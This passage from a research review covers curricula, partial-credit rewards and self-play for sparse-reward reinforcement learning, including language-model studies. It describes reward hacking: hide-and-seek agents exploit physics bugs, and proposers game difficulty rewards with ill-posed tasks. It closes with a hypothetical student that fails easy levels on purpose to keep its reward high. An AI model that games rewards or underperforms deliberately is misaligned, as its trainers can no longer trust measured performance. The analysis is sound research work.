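| Easier puzzles in the mix | Target learned? | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| 5 branches of 5 nodes | yes | solved both kinds |
| 2 branches of 5 nodes | no | often tried only two branches before answering |
| 5 branches of 2 nodes | no | looked up the answer in the list of connections |
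| all three kinds | yes | solved all kinds |

In the two failed mixes, the average training reward levelled off at about 0.5, because the model solved the easy half and none of the hard half. A teacher that used only success rates might not distinguish the useful easy puzzles from the useless ones.

Prakash and Buvanesh recommend mixing in every available difficulty, so that nobody has to guess which one will help. Their test included the five-by-five puzzles, which already worked alone. It shows that the unhelpful puzzles did no serious harm, but a mix without any suitable puzzles might still fail. The test also changed the task distribution without using a teacher, since the proportions stayed fixed throughout training. The result is therefore evidence for adding easier levels, but only indirect evidence for automatic curricula.

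### Why the step rewards didn't help

VinePPO and progress rewards both value a step by how much it raises the chance of finishing:

value of a step = success rate when continuing after it − success rate when continuing before it

If every continuation fails, both rates are zero, and so is the value of the step. For example, after three correct presses, random play opens the 20-press lock only once in 131,072 attempts. A few trial continuations will almost certainly all fail, so the third press gets no credit even though it was correct. This kind of reward is nearly as rare as the task reward.

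A better prover can produce non-zero step values, but this didn't help the student when Prakash and Buvanesh tried it. They trained one prover only on five-by-five puzzles and another on a mix of five-by-five and target puzzles. The provers solved about 65 and 85 per cent of the target puzzles, and their step values were non-zero about 50 and 60 per cent of the time, respectively. The student still solved nothing, and its answers often degenerated into repeated characters or words. The researchers suspect that the provers were too unlike the student. A step that helps a prover can be useless to a student that doesn't know how to continue from it.

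These provers also weaken the case for step rewards in this task. Practice on easier puzzles had already produced a model that could solve most of the target puzzles, so there was little need to use it to provide rewards for another student.

The diversity method failed for a different reason. It gives failed attempts very large weights when almost every attempt fails, and the resulting updates push the model towards repetitive text. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model kept training stable, but the success rate stayed at zero.

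### A puzzle family that partial credit unlocks

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result with an added reward in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a text language for describing the factories and wrote new puzzles, so the model couldn't have seen solutions before. In the HAS family of puzzles, a factory must accept any robot whose tape contains a certain pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

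Qwen3-4B, the model they trained, solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Each puzzle has a set of test tapes, so there are two possible rewards. The pass/fail reward is 1 if the factory handles every tape correctly and 0 otherwise. The per-test reward is the share of tapes it handles correctly.

- With only the pass/fail reward, training stalled.
- With only the per-test reward, the score rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off, while fewer than 0.01 per cent of attempts passed every test.
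- With the per-test reward first and then the pass/fail reward, the model spent about 450 more steps solving less than 1 per cent of the puzzles. Its success rate then rose abruptly to nearly 100 per cent.

The per-test reward is a proxy, and a student could get stuck optimizing it. If a correct factory accepts half the test tapes, a factory that accepts every tape earns 0.5 without checking the pattern. Improving on that may require a completely different design that scores worse at first.

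The warm-up still helped because it made complete solutions slightly less rare. Sun and colleagues sampled 768 attempts per training step. At a success rate of 0.01 per cent, one attempt succeeds about every 13 steps, which gives the pass/fail reward a success to reinforce. Saving successful attempts and reusing them made the jump come sooner, although the model then took longer to converge.

The researchers also tested a curriculum in place of the warm-up. The model first practised on basic puzzles, then on one of two intermediate families, and finally on HAS. The two families were about equally difficult:

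- REGEX puzzles ask whether a tape matches a pattern, such as one or more repeats of blue, red, blue. After practising on these, the model mastered HAS almost completely.
- COMPR puzzles treat the colours as binary digits and ask, for example, whether the number is at least 27. After practising on these, the model made little progress on HAS.

REGEX and HAS both involve finding patterns, while COMPR involves comparing numbers. Difficulty alone therefore doesn't identify a good intermediate level, as the graph puzzles also showed. Sun and colleagues prefer the warm-up because it doesn't require a related family. But the warm-up failed on the harder PREPEND family, where the per-test score rose modestly and then levelled off, and the model never solved a whole puzzle.

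### What each remedy needs

The two studies are compatible because their added rewards measure different things. The per-test reward in Manufactoria gives credit for what a failed attempt got right. The step rewards in the graph puzzles measure whether the student or prover can finish from a given point, so if that model is weak, they are zero until it succeeds. A reward for each correct node in a path would be closer to the Manufactoria reward, but none of the methods in the graph study used one.

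An added reward can help only if the student earns partial credit before its first success, but that isn't enough. The student with a strong prover received step rewards about half the time and learned nothing useful, and the PREPEND student earned partial credit without ever finishing. Similarly, easier levels can help only if the student sometimes solves them and learns something from them that it needs for the target.

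Which remedy takes less work depends on what the designer already has. *T1* (2026) describes a language model trained to carry out tasks in a command-line terminal. With an all-or-nothing reward, the model scored only zeros on many tasks, so the developers rewarded it for each check it passed. This was possible because they had written many separate checks for each task. A second collection of tasks, TMax-15k, had too few checks for this approach.

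*AlphaCNOT* (2026) also supports adding a reward. Its student has to turn a grid of zeros and ones into a target grid, a problem that arises in simplifying quantum circuits. An untrained student had no chance of solving a puzzle, and the developers decided against a curriculum because they would have had to define easy and hard puzzles. They first rewarded closeness to the target grid, then trained the student with only the reward for a full solution. This combination did better than the closeness reward alone. However, easy puzzles might not have been hard to make, because the allowed moves can be undone. A designer could start from the target grid and apply a few random moves, much as Florensa and colleagues worked backwards from an inserted key.

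### How large can the gaps between levels be?

If a designer mixes levels of different difficulty, the student may work through them in order without a teacher. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, analyse when this happens. Their problems consist of L steps, and a correct final answer earns the only reward. Let Δ be the probability of the correct next step minus the probability of an unrelated one. The learning signal from problems of length L is then proportional to

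Δ^L × (1 − Δ)

The first factor is small when the student rarely completes all L steps, and the second is small when the student has little left to learn. The table gives the signal for three lengths, assuming for simplicity that Δ is the same for all three.

| Δ | 5 steps | 15 steps | 45 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.00002 | about 10^−14 |
| 0.9 | 0.059 | 0.021 | 0.0009 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.006 |

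At first, the student learns only from the 5-step problems. By the time Δ reaches 0.9, the 15-step problems also provide a useful signal, and they help raise Δ until the 45-step problems do too. Without the 15-step problems, the student has to keep improving on 5-step problems it has nearly mastered, which provide less and less signal. Training then plateaus for a long time before the 45-step problems suddenly become learnable.

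In a small network built to match the theory, training on a mix of problems of lengths 5, 15 and 45 went smoothly. With only lengths 5 and 35, performance on the longer problems stayed near zero throughout training.

Huang and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained language models to multiply. Qwen2.5-1.5B learned nothing in 1,000 steps when trained only on pairs of five-digit numbers. When trained on every length from three to nine digits, it learned the shorter ones first and eventually got some nine-digit products right. It never solved a nine-digit problem when the training lengths were only three, six and nine digits.

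The theory assumes that the model can already carry out each step and only has to learn to combine them, and that hard problems differ from easy ones only in length. These assumptions fit multiplication fairly well, but the theory can't explain why REGEX helped with HAS and COMPR didn't, since those families differ in the kind of reasoning they require.

### Can variety replace an exploration bonus?

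*Sample Efficient Myopic Exploration Through Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that random actions can be enough to find a distant reward if the student has many different tasks. In the paper's example, the only reward in a hallway is N steps from the start. The student is also given tasks with goals at every shorter distance, and it tries each task using the policies it has learned for all of them, occasionally taking a random action instead.

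Suppose the student can already reach the goal at distance 19 and wants to reach distance 20. At step h, it departs from its learned policy with probability 1/(h + 1). It has to follow the policy for 19 steps and then depart from it once:

(1/2 × 2/3 × … × 19/20) × 1/21 = 1/420

The method picks one of the 20 policies at random for each episode, so the chance is at least 1 in 8,400. With purely random steps, it would be about 1 in a million.

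The number of episodes now grows polynomially with the length of the hallway, but it can still be large. Adding the expected waiting times for all the goals, and counting practice on every task, gives up to 1.2 million episodes for 20 steps, which is no better than direct search. For 40 steps, the same calculation gives about 37 million, compared with about a trillion for direct search. Moving the start back along the 20-press lock took only about 40 episodes, because the designer knew which level to practise next. A good order can therefore greatly reduce the number of episodes needed, even when variety alone would eventually work.

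The general proof also requires a very large set of tasks. In the simplest case, each state needs a separate goal at every time step, or 100,000 tasks for an environment with 1,000 states and 100 steps. All the tasks must share the same rules of movement and differ only in their rewards. The proof also assumes a method that can find good policies from stored experience.

Xu and colleagues looked for the same effect in the two-legged walker that Portelas and colleagues had used. Students trained on low obstacles mastered an average of 28.1 of the 121 test courses, compared with 41.6 for those trained on medium obstacles and 11.5 for those trained on high ones. ALP-GMM, the learning-progress teacher, also selected medium heights more often. But each student saw only a narrow range of heights, so the result supports the value of intermediate difficulty at least as much as the value of variety.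 The walker also earns points for any forward movement, so this is a weak test of exploration without frequent rewards.

*Understanding the Complexity Gains of Single-Task RL with a Curriculum* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) gives an earlier proof for a fixed sequence of tasks. The student begins each task with the policy it learned on the previous one and starts some episodes from states that policy tends to visit. This reduces the upper bound on the training needed from exponential to polynomial in the number of states, without an exploration bonus.

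However, the sequence of tasks must be very gradual. The allowed difference between neighbouring tasks shrinks with the square of the number of states, so ten times as many states can require a hundred times as many tasks. Li and colleagues also assume that the student starts with a nearly optimal policy for the first task and that every state has some chance of being a starting state. The second assumption already removes part of the exploration problem.

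### Montezuma's Revenge

Before language models, researchers usually tested exploration methods on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. In 2018, the agent in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* averaged about 8,000 points with a novelty bonus added to the game score. The bonus was the error of a network trained to predict a fixed network's output for each screen, so familiar screens earned a smaller bonus.

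In the same year, Salimans and Chen's agent scored 74,500 points with no bonus, using starting states from a recorded game. The comparison is unfair because the recorded player had already scored 71,500. The recording supplied the route, so the agent didn't have to discover it, but it did have to learn to play it reliably.

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) removed the need for a recording in *Go-Explore*:

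1. The program stores game states that it has reached, treating states as the same if small, simplified versions of their screens match.
2. It picks a stored state, favouring those it has seldom visited, and restores the game to that point.
3. It takes random actions from there and stores any new states it finds.
4. Once it has found a high-scoring route, it trains a neural network by moving the start backwards along the route, as Salimans and Chen did.

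Agents trained with Go-Explore averaged more than 43,000 points without any game-specific knowledge. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that an agent with a novelty bonus can use up the bonus near a promising area, wander off and never learn to return. Go-Explore returns the agent directly to promising areas it has already found.

Go-Explore still measures novelty, but uses it to choose starting points instead of adding it to the reward. A state that looks new for trivial reasons can waste practice time, but the final agent can't earn points by staying there. The advantage depends on the ability to restore the game to any saved state, which the agent with the bonus didn't need. A later version learned to return to saved states by playing instead.

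### Opponents as a curriculum

Training against opponents who are also learning can also create a curriculum, because the opponents' behaviour is part of each student's level and changes as they improve. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI tested this with hide-and-seek in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019). At each time step, the hiders earn 1 point if all of them are out of the seekers' sight and lose 1 otherwise. The seekers get the opposite reward. The simulated playground contains walls, boxes and ramps, which players can move and lock in place. The seekers can't move for the first 40 per cent of each game.

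Nothing in the reward mentions boxes or ramps, but the two teams went through six stages:

1. The seekers learned to chase and the hiders to run away.
2. After about 25 million games, the hiders built shelters from boxes.
3. After another 75 million, the seekers used ramps to climb in.
4. About 10 million games later, the hiders moved the ramps to the edge of the playground and locked them there.
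5. After about 380 million games in total, the seekers climbed a locked ramp onto a box and rode the box to the shelter.
6. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before they built the shelter.

The researchers compared this with training on exploration bonuses alone, in the same kind of environment. With a visit-count bonus based only on box positions, the agent moved around and pushed boxes a lot. When the bonus also covered rotation and speed, or everything the agent could observe, the agent moved the boxes much less. A designer therefore had to decide in advance which features mattered, whereas competition made boxes useful without that choice. A random network distillation bonus did slightly better than visit counts when both covered everything the agent could observe.

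How far boxes move is only a rough measure of skill, so Baker and colleagues also gave the agents five new tasks. On three of them, agents that had played hide-and-seek learned slightly faster and scored slightly higher than agents trained with the visit-count bonus or from scratch. On a test of counting hidden objects, the hide-and-seek agents did slightly worse than those with the bonus. On a test of building a shelter, they learned slightly more slowly than agents with no earlier training, even though they had built shelters in the game. OpenAI's *Emergent tool use* concludes that the agents couldn't readily use this skill in other contexts.

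In this comparison, practice through competition produced somewhat more useful skills than practice with a bonus. That doesn't show whether a bonus would have helped in hide-and-seek itself, because the agents with bonuses had no opponents and no task reward.

Competition also made the agents good at finding errors in the simulated physics. Players could ride a box because they could move themselves without touching the ground, and a box they were holding moved with them. Packt Hub, a technology site, lists other exploits that the researchers found. Some hiders removed ramps from the playground by exploiting how objects collide, and some seekers launched themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. In rare cases, hiders picked up a box and ran away with it endlessly. The researchers discouraged this by subtracting 10 points when a player went too far outside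 the playground.

The seekers who rode boxes did find the hiders, so the reward was correct. The fault was in the environment, and a stronger opponent meant the seekers had more to gain from discovering that fault. The experiment also penalized agents for leaving the playground, so, like the XLand experiments, it combined a curriculum with an added reward.

### Combining the two remedies

A designer can also try the remedies in turn. If training with partial credit stalls, as it did with PREPEND, the designer could switch to easier puzzles. If no suitable puzzles exist, a second model can write them, as in the work of Sundaram and colleagues.

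In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) apply a curriculum to the reward itself. They train language models to write stories and answer health questions, tasks where no program can check whether an answer is correct. A rubric lists the qualities of a good answer, such as a clear plot. The prompts stay the same throughout, so this report calls the method a changing reward, not a curriculum of levels.

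Training starts with one criterion. A frozen copy of the original model compares the student's answers to the same prompt in pairs, and an answer's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. For stories, a new criterion is added every 100 steps and gets half the total weight, while the earlier criteria split the other half equally. With five criteria, each of the four earlier ones counts for 12.5 per cent.

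Motwani and colleagues chose this schedule after training the student on a single criterion. The student kept improving on that criterion, but the overall quality of its stories peaked after about 100 steps and then fell. The schedule changes the target at that point to keep the gains and avoid the decline. The table separates the effect of the growing rubric from that of comparing answers in pairs.

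| Training method | Stories: wins against the original model | Health answers: improvement in score |
|---|---|---|
| full rubric from the start, scored one answer at a time | 57.5% | 8.3% |
| full rubric from the start, pairs compared | 69.6% | not reported |
| growing rubric, scored one answer at a time | 55.7% | 13.4% |
| growing rubric, pairs compared | 73.9% | 14.6% |

For stories, most of the gain came from comparing pairs, and the growing rubric alone didn't help. For health answers, the growing rubric produced most of the gain, perhaps because the criteria for those answers are easier to check. Three professional annotators preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's in 70.5 per cent of comparisons.

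The order of the criteria seemed to matter less than the order of levels in a curriculum. Three random orders produced win rates between 73.9 and 81.0 per cent, with no sign that easy criteria have to come first. The method also doesn't face a zero-reward barrier, because one of two stories can win a comparison even if both are poor.

Adding an exploration bonus to the full method lowered the win rate for stories from 73.9 to 60.0 per cent. With a further reward for usefulness, the win rate was 66.0 per cent. On a second writing test, both versions scored about 82, up from 80.9 for the full method alone.

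## Can the teacher's own score be gamed?

A curriculum leaves the student's task reward unchanged, but the teacher still chooses which levels to practise using a score such as learning progress, learnability or estimated regret. These scores are proxies too, in this case for how much practising a level improves the student on the target tasks. Replacing auxiliary rewards with a curriculum might therefore only move the gaming from the student's reward to the teacher's score.

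How much this matters depends on how the teacher uses the score. Some teachers use it to choose among randomly generated levels, while others are neural networks that learn to generate high-scoring levels. Suppose one random level in 1,000 is like the unlearnable coin flip described earlier, which gets the highest possible learnability score. A teacher that tests 5,000 random levels and keeps the best 1,000 will find about five coin flips, so they will make up at most about 0.5 per cent of the levels it keeps. A teacher trained to generate levels that maximize learnability could learn to produce only coin flips.

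### How accurate are the estimates of regret?

Robust PLR and ACCEL look for levels with high regret, but they estimate it from the student's predictions. *No Regrets* tested two of these estimates, positive value loss and MaxMC, in JaxNav, a simulation where a wheeled robot uses distance sensors to steer around obstacles to a goal. The researchers collected 2,500 random levels on which a trained student's success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1. They then ran the student on these levels again and compared both estimates with its success rates.

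MaxMC did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly with success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but it was so noisy that many levels the student had already mastered scored as high as levels the student was still learning. These correlations are weaker than the paper's abstract suggests, but they help explain why the teachers keep replaying solved levels.

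The researchers suspect that the student's value function causes the problem. The robot sees only part of the map, so it can't predict its return well. Suppose it always solves a level worth 1 point but predicts an average return of only 0.6. MaxMC is then 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, although the true regret is 0. Now suppose the robot has a one-in-ten chance of solving a harder level but hasn't solved it yet. Its highest return so far is 0, so MaxMC is 0 or below, although the true regret is 0.9. The teacher therefore replays the first level, where the student has nothing left to learn.

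### Measuring success directly

*No Regrets* replaces these estimates with a method called Sampling For Learnability. With the default settings, it works as follows:

1. The teacher generates 5,000 random levels and runs the student on each for 2,000 steps without training it.
2. It calculates the success rate p on each level and keeps the 1,000 levels with the highest p(1 − p).
3. The student trains for 50 updates on batches of 256 levels, half from this list and half newly generated.
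4. The teacher makes a new list and the cycle repeats.

The researchers also introduced a stricter test. Earlier studies mostly used a few hand-designed levels, which can't show how a student does in its worst cases. In the new test, the student plays 10,000 random solvable levels ten times each, then replays the levels where it did worst. The researchers report only the replay results, because some levels will be among the worst through bad luck.

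With one robot in JaxNav, all methods had similar average success rates, but Sampling For Learnability did better on the worst levels. With four robots, the regret-based methods did no better than random levels, and Sampling For Learnability beat them all. In ordinary grid mazes, most methods did about equally well on the hand-designed tests, but Sampling For Learnability again did significantly better on the worst levels. It also beat prioritized level replay and random levels in XLand-Minigrid when given the same computing time as prioritized level replay.

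These results could mean that regret is the wrong target or that the estimates of it are bad. To find out which, the researchers kept the procedure but generated only solvable levels and scored them by 1 − p, the student's failure rate. A perfect student would always succeed on solvable levels, so 1 − p is close to the true regret. In the tests with one robot, this was the only method that matched Sampling For Learnability, which suggests that the estimates are the problem.

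Half of each batch in this experiment still consisted of random levels, which gave the student some easier practice. The result therefore doesn't conflict with the earlier lock example, where a teacher with exact regret would choose a level that is far too hard. The control isn't a practical method, because a teacher usually can't tell which levels are solvable. When the researchers allowed unsolvable levels, the same score did badly because it favoured those levels.

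Sampling For Learnability assumes that levels end in clear success or failure and that their outcomes don't depend on chance, which rules out the coin flip. It also needs many extra episodes, which took little time here because the simulators could run many levels in parallel.

### An estimate based on disappointments

Mead and colleagues argue that both older estimates favour levels where the student does well. Positive value loss rises when the student does better than it predicted, and MaxMC needs at least one high return. Their alternative, Maximised Negative Advantage (MNA), measures how far the student's prospects fall during an episode. For a stretch of n steps, it calculates

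drop = highest predicted return along the way − predicted return at the end

where each prediction includes any rewards already collected during the stretch, with the usual discounting. MNA averages these drops over all starting points in the episode and over different values of n, with less weight on longer stretches.

Suppose the student predicts a return of 0.6 at the start, 0.8 when it approaches an apparent exit, and 0.1 when it finds a locked door there. The drop between the last two predictions is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. If the prediction of 0.8 was accurate and the environment isn't random, the best policy must earn at least 0.8 on this level. The final prediction of 0.1 estimates what the current policy earns, so the drop estimates regret.

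The table shows the share of hand-designed test levels that students solved, averaged over eight training runs. In Sokoban, the player has to push boxes onto marked squares.

| Teacher | Score | Plain mazes | Mazes with a locked door | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random levels | none | 76% | 52% | 0% |
| Sampling For Learnability | p(1 − p) | 88% | 68% | 2% |
| prioritized level replay | positive value loss | 75% | 3% | 13% |
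| prioritized level replay | MaxMC | 83% | 29% | 36% |
| prioritized level replay | MNA | 92% | 84% | 36% |
| ACCEL | positive value loss | 87% | 45% | 16% |
| ACCEL | MaxMC | 86% | 72% | 51% |
| ACCEL | MNA | 91% | 90% | 21% |

In the mazes with a locked door, prioritized level replay with either older estimate did much worse than random levels, so a poor score can be worse than none. MNA mostly fixed this, but in Sokoban ACCEL did far better with MaxMC than with MNA. Mead and colleagues suggest that solvable Sokoban levels are often hard already, so a score that favours difficulty is less useful there. Learnability doesn't always work either. Sampling For Learnability achieved almost nothing in Sokoban, where most random levels are impossible.

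### From choosing levels to building them

The same researchers also used these scores to train their teacher, which builds each part of a maze just before the student sees it. When the teacher trained to maximize MNA, its students solved 96 per cent of the plain mazes and 93 per cent of those with a locked door. When it trained to maximize positive value loss or MaxMC, its students did no better than students trained on random levels, and usually did worse.

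In the plain mazes, prioritized level replay and ACCEL used the older estimates to choose among existing levels, and they roughly matched random levels or beat them by up to 11 percentage points. The advantage disappeared when a teacher optimized the same estimates directly. A trained teacher may also produce less varied levels than a random generator, but a teacher with the same design did well using MNA, so the difference came from the choice of score.

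### Language models that write their own problems

In proposer-solver self-play, a language model writes tasks in one role and attempts them in another, and reinforcement learning trains it in both. Absolute Zero (2025), a well-known example, uses tasks that involve short programs. It checks answers by running the code, so the proposer can't make a wrong answer count as correct. R-Zero, a later system, has no such check and relies on a majority vote among the solver's answers.

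The proposer usually earns a reward for tasks that the solver finds neither trivial nor impossible. If p is the solver's success rate, one common version of this reward is 1 − p, or zero if the solver never succeeds. Sundaram and colleagues call this a learnability reward, although it differs from p(1 − p). Another version is 1 − 2|p − ½|, which peaks when the solver succeeds half the time.

| Solver's success rate p | 1 − p, or 0 if p = 0 | 1 − 2\|p − ½\| |
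|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 32 | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| 1/2 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Neither formula depends on whether a task makes sense. Suppose the proposer gives 398 as the answer to 17 × 24, as in the earlier example. If the solver makes the same mistake once in 32 attempts, the first formula gives the proposer a reward of 0.97. With the correct answer, the reward would be almost zero, because the solver nearly always gets it right. The second formula gives the maximum reward for asking whether an unspecified number is even, if the solver says yes half the time and the proposer has marked "yes" as correct.

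In *Skill Self-Play*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) warn that rewarding only medium difficulty often leads proposers to write ill-posed or unsolvable tasks. The proposer doesn't have to plan this, because if a badly written question happens to earn a high reward, training makes similar questions more likely.

*Socratic-SWE* (Xiao, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) adapted several self-play methods to fixing bugs in real software. Before self-play, the model solved 42.6 per cent of the problems in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. After successive rounds, it solved 43.2, 42.0 and 41.8 per cent with R-Zero, and 44.2, 45.0 and 44.4 per cent with Absolute Zero. The paper attributes R-Zero's decline to noisy votes and suggests that other methods may have suffered from reward hacking or a loss of variety. But the benchmark has 500 problems, so R-Zero finished only four problems below its starting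 point, and the scores alone don't show what went wrong.

### Paying the teacher for the student's improvement

Sundaram and colleagues looked more closely at what teachers write. Their method, SOAR, uses a grounded teacher reward, which is based on the student's measured improvement on real target tasks. The targets were the competition maths problems mentioned earlier, which a small Llama model had failed in all 128 attempts. Two copies of that model served as teacher and student.

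SOAR has two training loops, one inside the other:

1. The teacher writes several sets of 64 maths problems with answers. Its prompt lists general topics such as algebra and geometry, and it never sees the target problems.
2. In the inner loop, four copies of the student each train on one set for 10 steps. The same happens for every other set.
3. The trained students attempt 64 of the target problems. The reward for a set is the average gain in accuracy over the student before this training.
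4. In the outer loop, reinforcement learning makes the teacher more likely to write sets with high rewards. The student normally returns to its earlier state.
5. If the teacher's average reward over three rounds exceeds one percentage point, a student trained on the best set becomes the new starting student. SOAR saves that set of problems.

The reward is noisy because one more solved problem out of 64 raises accuracy by 1.6 percentage points. Averaging over four students reduces the noise. Replacing the starting student also changes the teacher's task, since problems that helped the old student may no longer help the new one.

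For comparison, the researchers trained teachers with the same procedure but gave them a reward of 1 − p for each problem, or zero if the student never solved it. They then trained new students on the real targets plus problems from each kind of teacher. The table shows the share of unseen hard problems that students solved at least once in 32 attempts. MATH and HARP are collections of competition problems.

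| Training | MATH | HARP |
|---|---|---|
| none | 7.5% | 6.4% |
| hard problems only | 9.6% | 8.2% |
| with problems from teachers paid for difficulty | 14.1% | 9.6% |
| with problems from teachers paid for improvement | 19.1% | 11.2% |
| with problems saved during SOAR | 18.9% | 12.3% |
| with 128 real MATH problems | 21.8% | 11.9% |
| with all 6,750 MATH training problems | 22.0% | 16.2% |

The untrained model scores above zero because it made new attempts, and it had a very small chance of solving some of the problems it had failed 128 times. Even after SOAR, a single attempt at a hard MATH problem succeeded only 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 per cent after training on hard problems alone. Results also varied a lot between runs. On MATH, the standard deviation was 5.3 points with the saved problems and 7.5 points with problems from teachers rewarded for difficulty.

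Much of that variation came from differences between teachers. The researchers trained three teachers with the difficulty reward. Problems from one led to little or no progress on any of the test collections, although some problems from the other two worked very well. Teachers rewarded for improvement, four for each collection, produced much more consistent results. One failure among three teachers shows that the difficulty reward is risky, but three are too few to estimate how often it fails.

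### Less variety, but more correct answers

Sundaram and colleagues also used the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct concepts a set contains, to measure how varied the problems were. A set of 128 identical problems scores 1, and a set of 128 problems with nothing in common scores 128. They asked another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to judge whether each problem was well posed and whether its answer was correct.

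| Source of problems | Vendi score | Well posed | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| untrained teacher | 34.9 | 53.6% | 23.2% |
| teachers paid for difficulty | 10.8 | 63.5% | 55.5% |
| teachers paid for improvement | 32.0 (MATH), 34.7 (HARP) | 70.0% | 36.5% |
| problems saved during SOAR | 28.3 | 64.6% | 32.8% |

Contrary to the usual warning, the difficulty reward didn't produce more ill-posed problems than the untrained teacher did, and the teachers trained on it wrote the highest share of correct answers. Giving no reward for problems the student never solves may have discouraged impossible questions. The failure was that the teachers' problems became less varied as their reward rose. A teacher can keep earning this reward with many versions of a few problem types, even if the student needs other skills for the targets.

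The saved problems helped the student even though only about a third had correct answers. One problem was to find x from an equation for f(x), but it gave no value for f(x) and listed the answer as 2. The researchers suggest that a problem's structure and concepts matter more than its answer when a student is stuck. The untrained teacher's problems passed the same format check but helped less reliably, so correct formatting doesn't explain the benefit.

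Wrong answers could still be harmful. Students in the MATH tests practised on the written problems for only 64 steps before switching to real ones, which had correct answers. The tests also covered only very hard problems, so they couldn't show whether students had picked up errors on easier ones.

Improvement on the target problems is also a proxy. If many target answers were small whole numbers, a teacher could raise its reward by training the student to guess small whole numbers. The results on unseen problems make severe overfitting unlikely, but the same guessing could also work on unseen problems from the same collection. The researchers therefore also tested students on OlympiadBench, a collection that SOAR hadn't used. Students trained only on its hard problems scored 6.9 per cent in 32 attempts. Adding problems saved from the MATH and HARP runs raised this to 10.6 and 12.0 per cent.

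### What SOAR costs

Training one teacher took 48 to 60 hours on 32 high-end graphics processors, or about 1,500 to 1,900 processor-hours. Training a new student took about 12 hours on eight processors, or about 96 processor-hours. Training a teacher therefore took 16 to 20 times as many processor-hours as training a student.

The researchers also trained students directly on the hard MATH problems with four times as many attempts per problem. This raised the score in the table from 9.6 to 12.4 per cent, still well below SOAR's 18.9. But it used only about four times the usual computation, much less than SOAR used. Training for longer didn't help, because scores on unseen problems fell late in training.

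If suitable problems already exist, using them takes much less compute, because no teacher has to be trained. On MATH, training on 128 real problems worked better than training on SOAR's problems. SOAR is more useful when nobody has suitable easier problems. On HARP, its saved problems did better than 128 ordinary HARP problems, which gave a score of 8.7 per cent. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that writing useful practice problems is a separate ability from solving hard ones. Their trained teacher was no better at solving the target problems than the original model.

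### Checking whether a task is valid

Huang and colleagues keep the reward for medium difficulty but pay it only for valid tasks:

proposer's reward = (1 if the task is valid, otherwise 0) × (1 − 2|p − ½|)

Half of the solver's training tasks come from "skills", which are packages of instructions, examples and checking code, each for one type of task. The proposer writes the other half freely. In the experiments on tool use, the model had to choose a software function and fill in its inputs. A task based on a skill had to have the right format and pass the skill's own checks, and the solver's most common answer in ten attempts had to match the proposer's. Freely written tasks skipped the skill's checks.

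Comparing answers removes many errors, but it can let bad tasks through. The proposer and solver start as copies of the same model, so they may make the same error. The question about whether an unspecified number is even would pass if the solver answered yes in six of ten attempts, and would earn a reward of 0.8. The comparison can also reject good tasks. If the solver makes the same mistake in most of its attempts at a hard problem, the correct answer fails the check.

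Self-play raised a small Qwen model's average tool-use score from 60.2 to 66.7 per cent with skills, and to 64.1 per cent without them. Both versions filtered tasks after writing them, and Huang and colleagues changed several things at once, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of the validity check. Ministral-3-8B gained 42.9 points with skills and almost none without them, because it couldn't write enough valid tasks on its own.

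Two other results show why a score needs continual correction. Keeping the solver that measured difficulty fixed lowered the Qwen model's final score by 3.0 points, because the measurements no longer matched the solver in training. The model also did worse on API-Bank, a tool-use benchmark, when all tasks came from skills than with the mixed set. A proposer that writes only tasks with good checks may therefore give the solver too narrow a range of practice.

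### Comparing a task with trusted problems

Xiao and colleagues use a reference set to judge whether a valid task is also useful. In their method, a language model writes repair tasks for real software projects. Each task has to refer to files that exist, and its tests have to run reliably and distinguish the faulty program from a repaired one. The proposer then earns

reward = (1 if the task is valid, otherwise 0) × cos(task gradient, reference gradient)

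The task gradient is the change that training on this task would make to the solver. The reference gradient is the average of that change over a set of trusted problems. The reward is the cosine between the two gradients, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed. For a solver with two parameters, a reference gradient of (1, 0) and a task gradient of (3, 4) would give a reward of 3/5 = 0.6.

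This approximates SOAR's reward with less compute, since it estimates the effect of training without training new students. It should also discourage coin flips, because random successes push the solver in random directions, which on average align poorly with the reference gradient. However, the cosine ignores the size of the change, so a task that teaches very little can still get a high reward if the change is in the right direction.

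After three rounds, the model solved 50.4 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 47.0 per cent for the best competing method. After five rounds, the scores had nearly levelled off at 52.0 and 48.0 per cent. Xiao and colleagues tested the effect of removing several parts of their method, but not the gradient reward, so its contribution is unknown. Removing the record of skills drawn from the model's past attempts caused the largest drop, 4.2 points. The solver also earned partial credit for each test it fixed, so this method also combined a curriculum with added rewards.

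The researchers acknowledge that a proposer rewarded in this way depends on the choice of reference problems. If those problems all involve one kind of fault, the proposer can earn high rewards without helping the model repair others. There is no clear sign of this over three rounds, since scores rose on all four benchmarks, which were separate from the reference set. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, the score rose from 10.1 to 14.6 per cent. More rounds of training would give the proposer more chances to exploit a gap in the reference set.

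### Could a student gain by failing?

The student might also influence the teacher. Suppose a teacher moves the student to hard levels after ten successes in a row on easy ones. A student that always plays as well as it can soon reaches the hard levels, where it succeeds half the time at first and averages 0.5 points per level. A student that deliberately fails every tenth easy level stays on the easy levels and averages 0.9.

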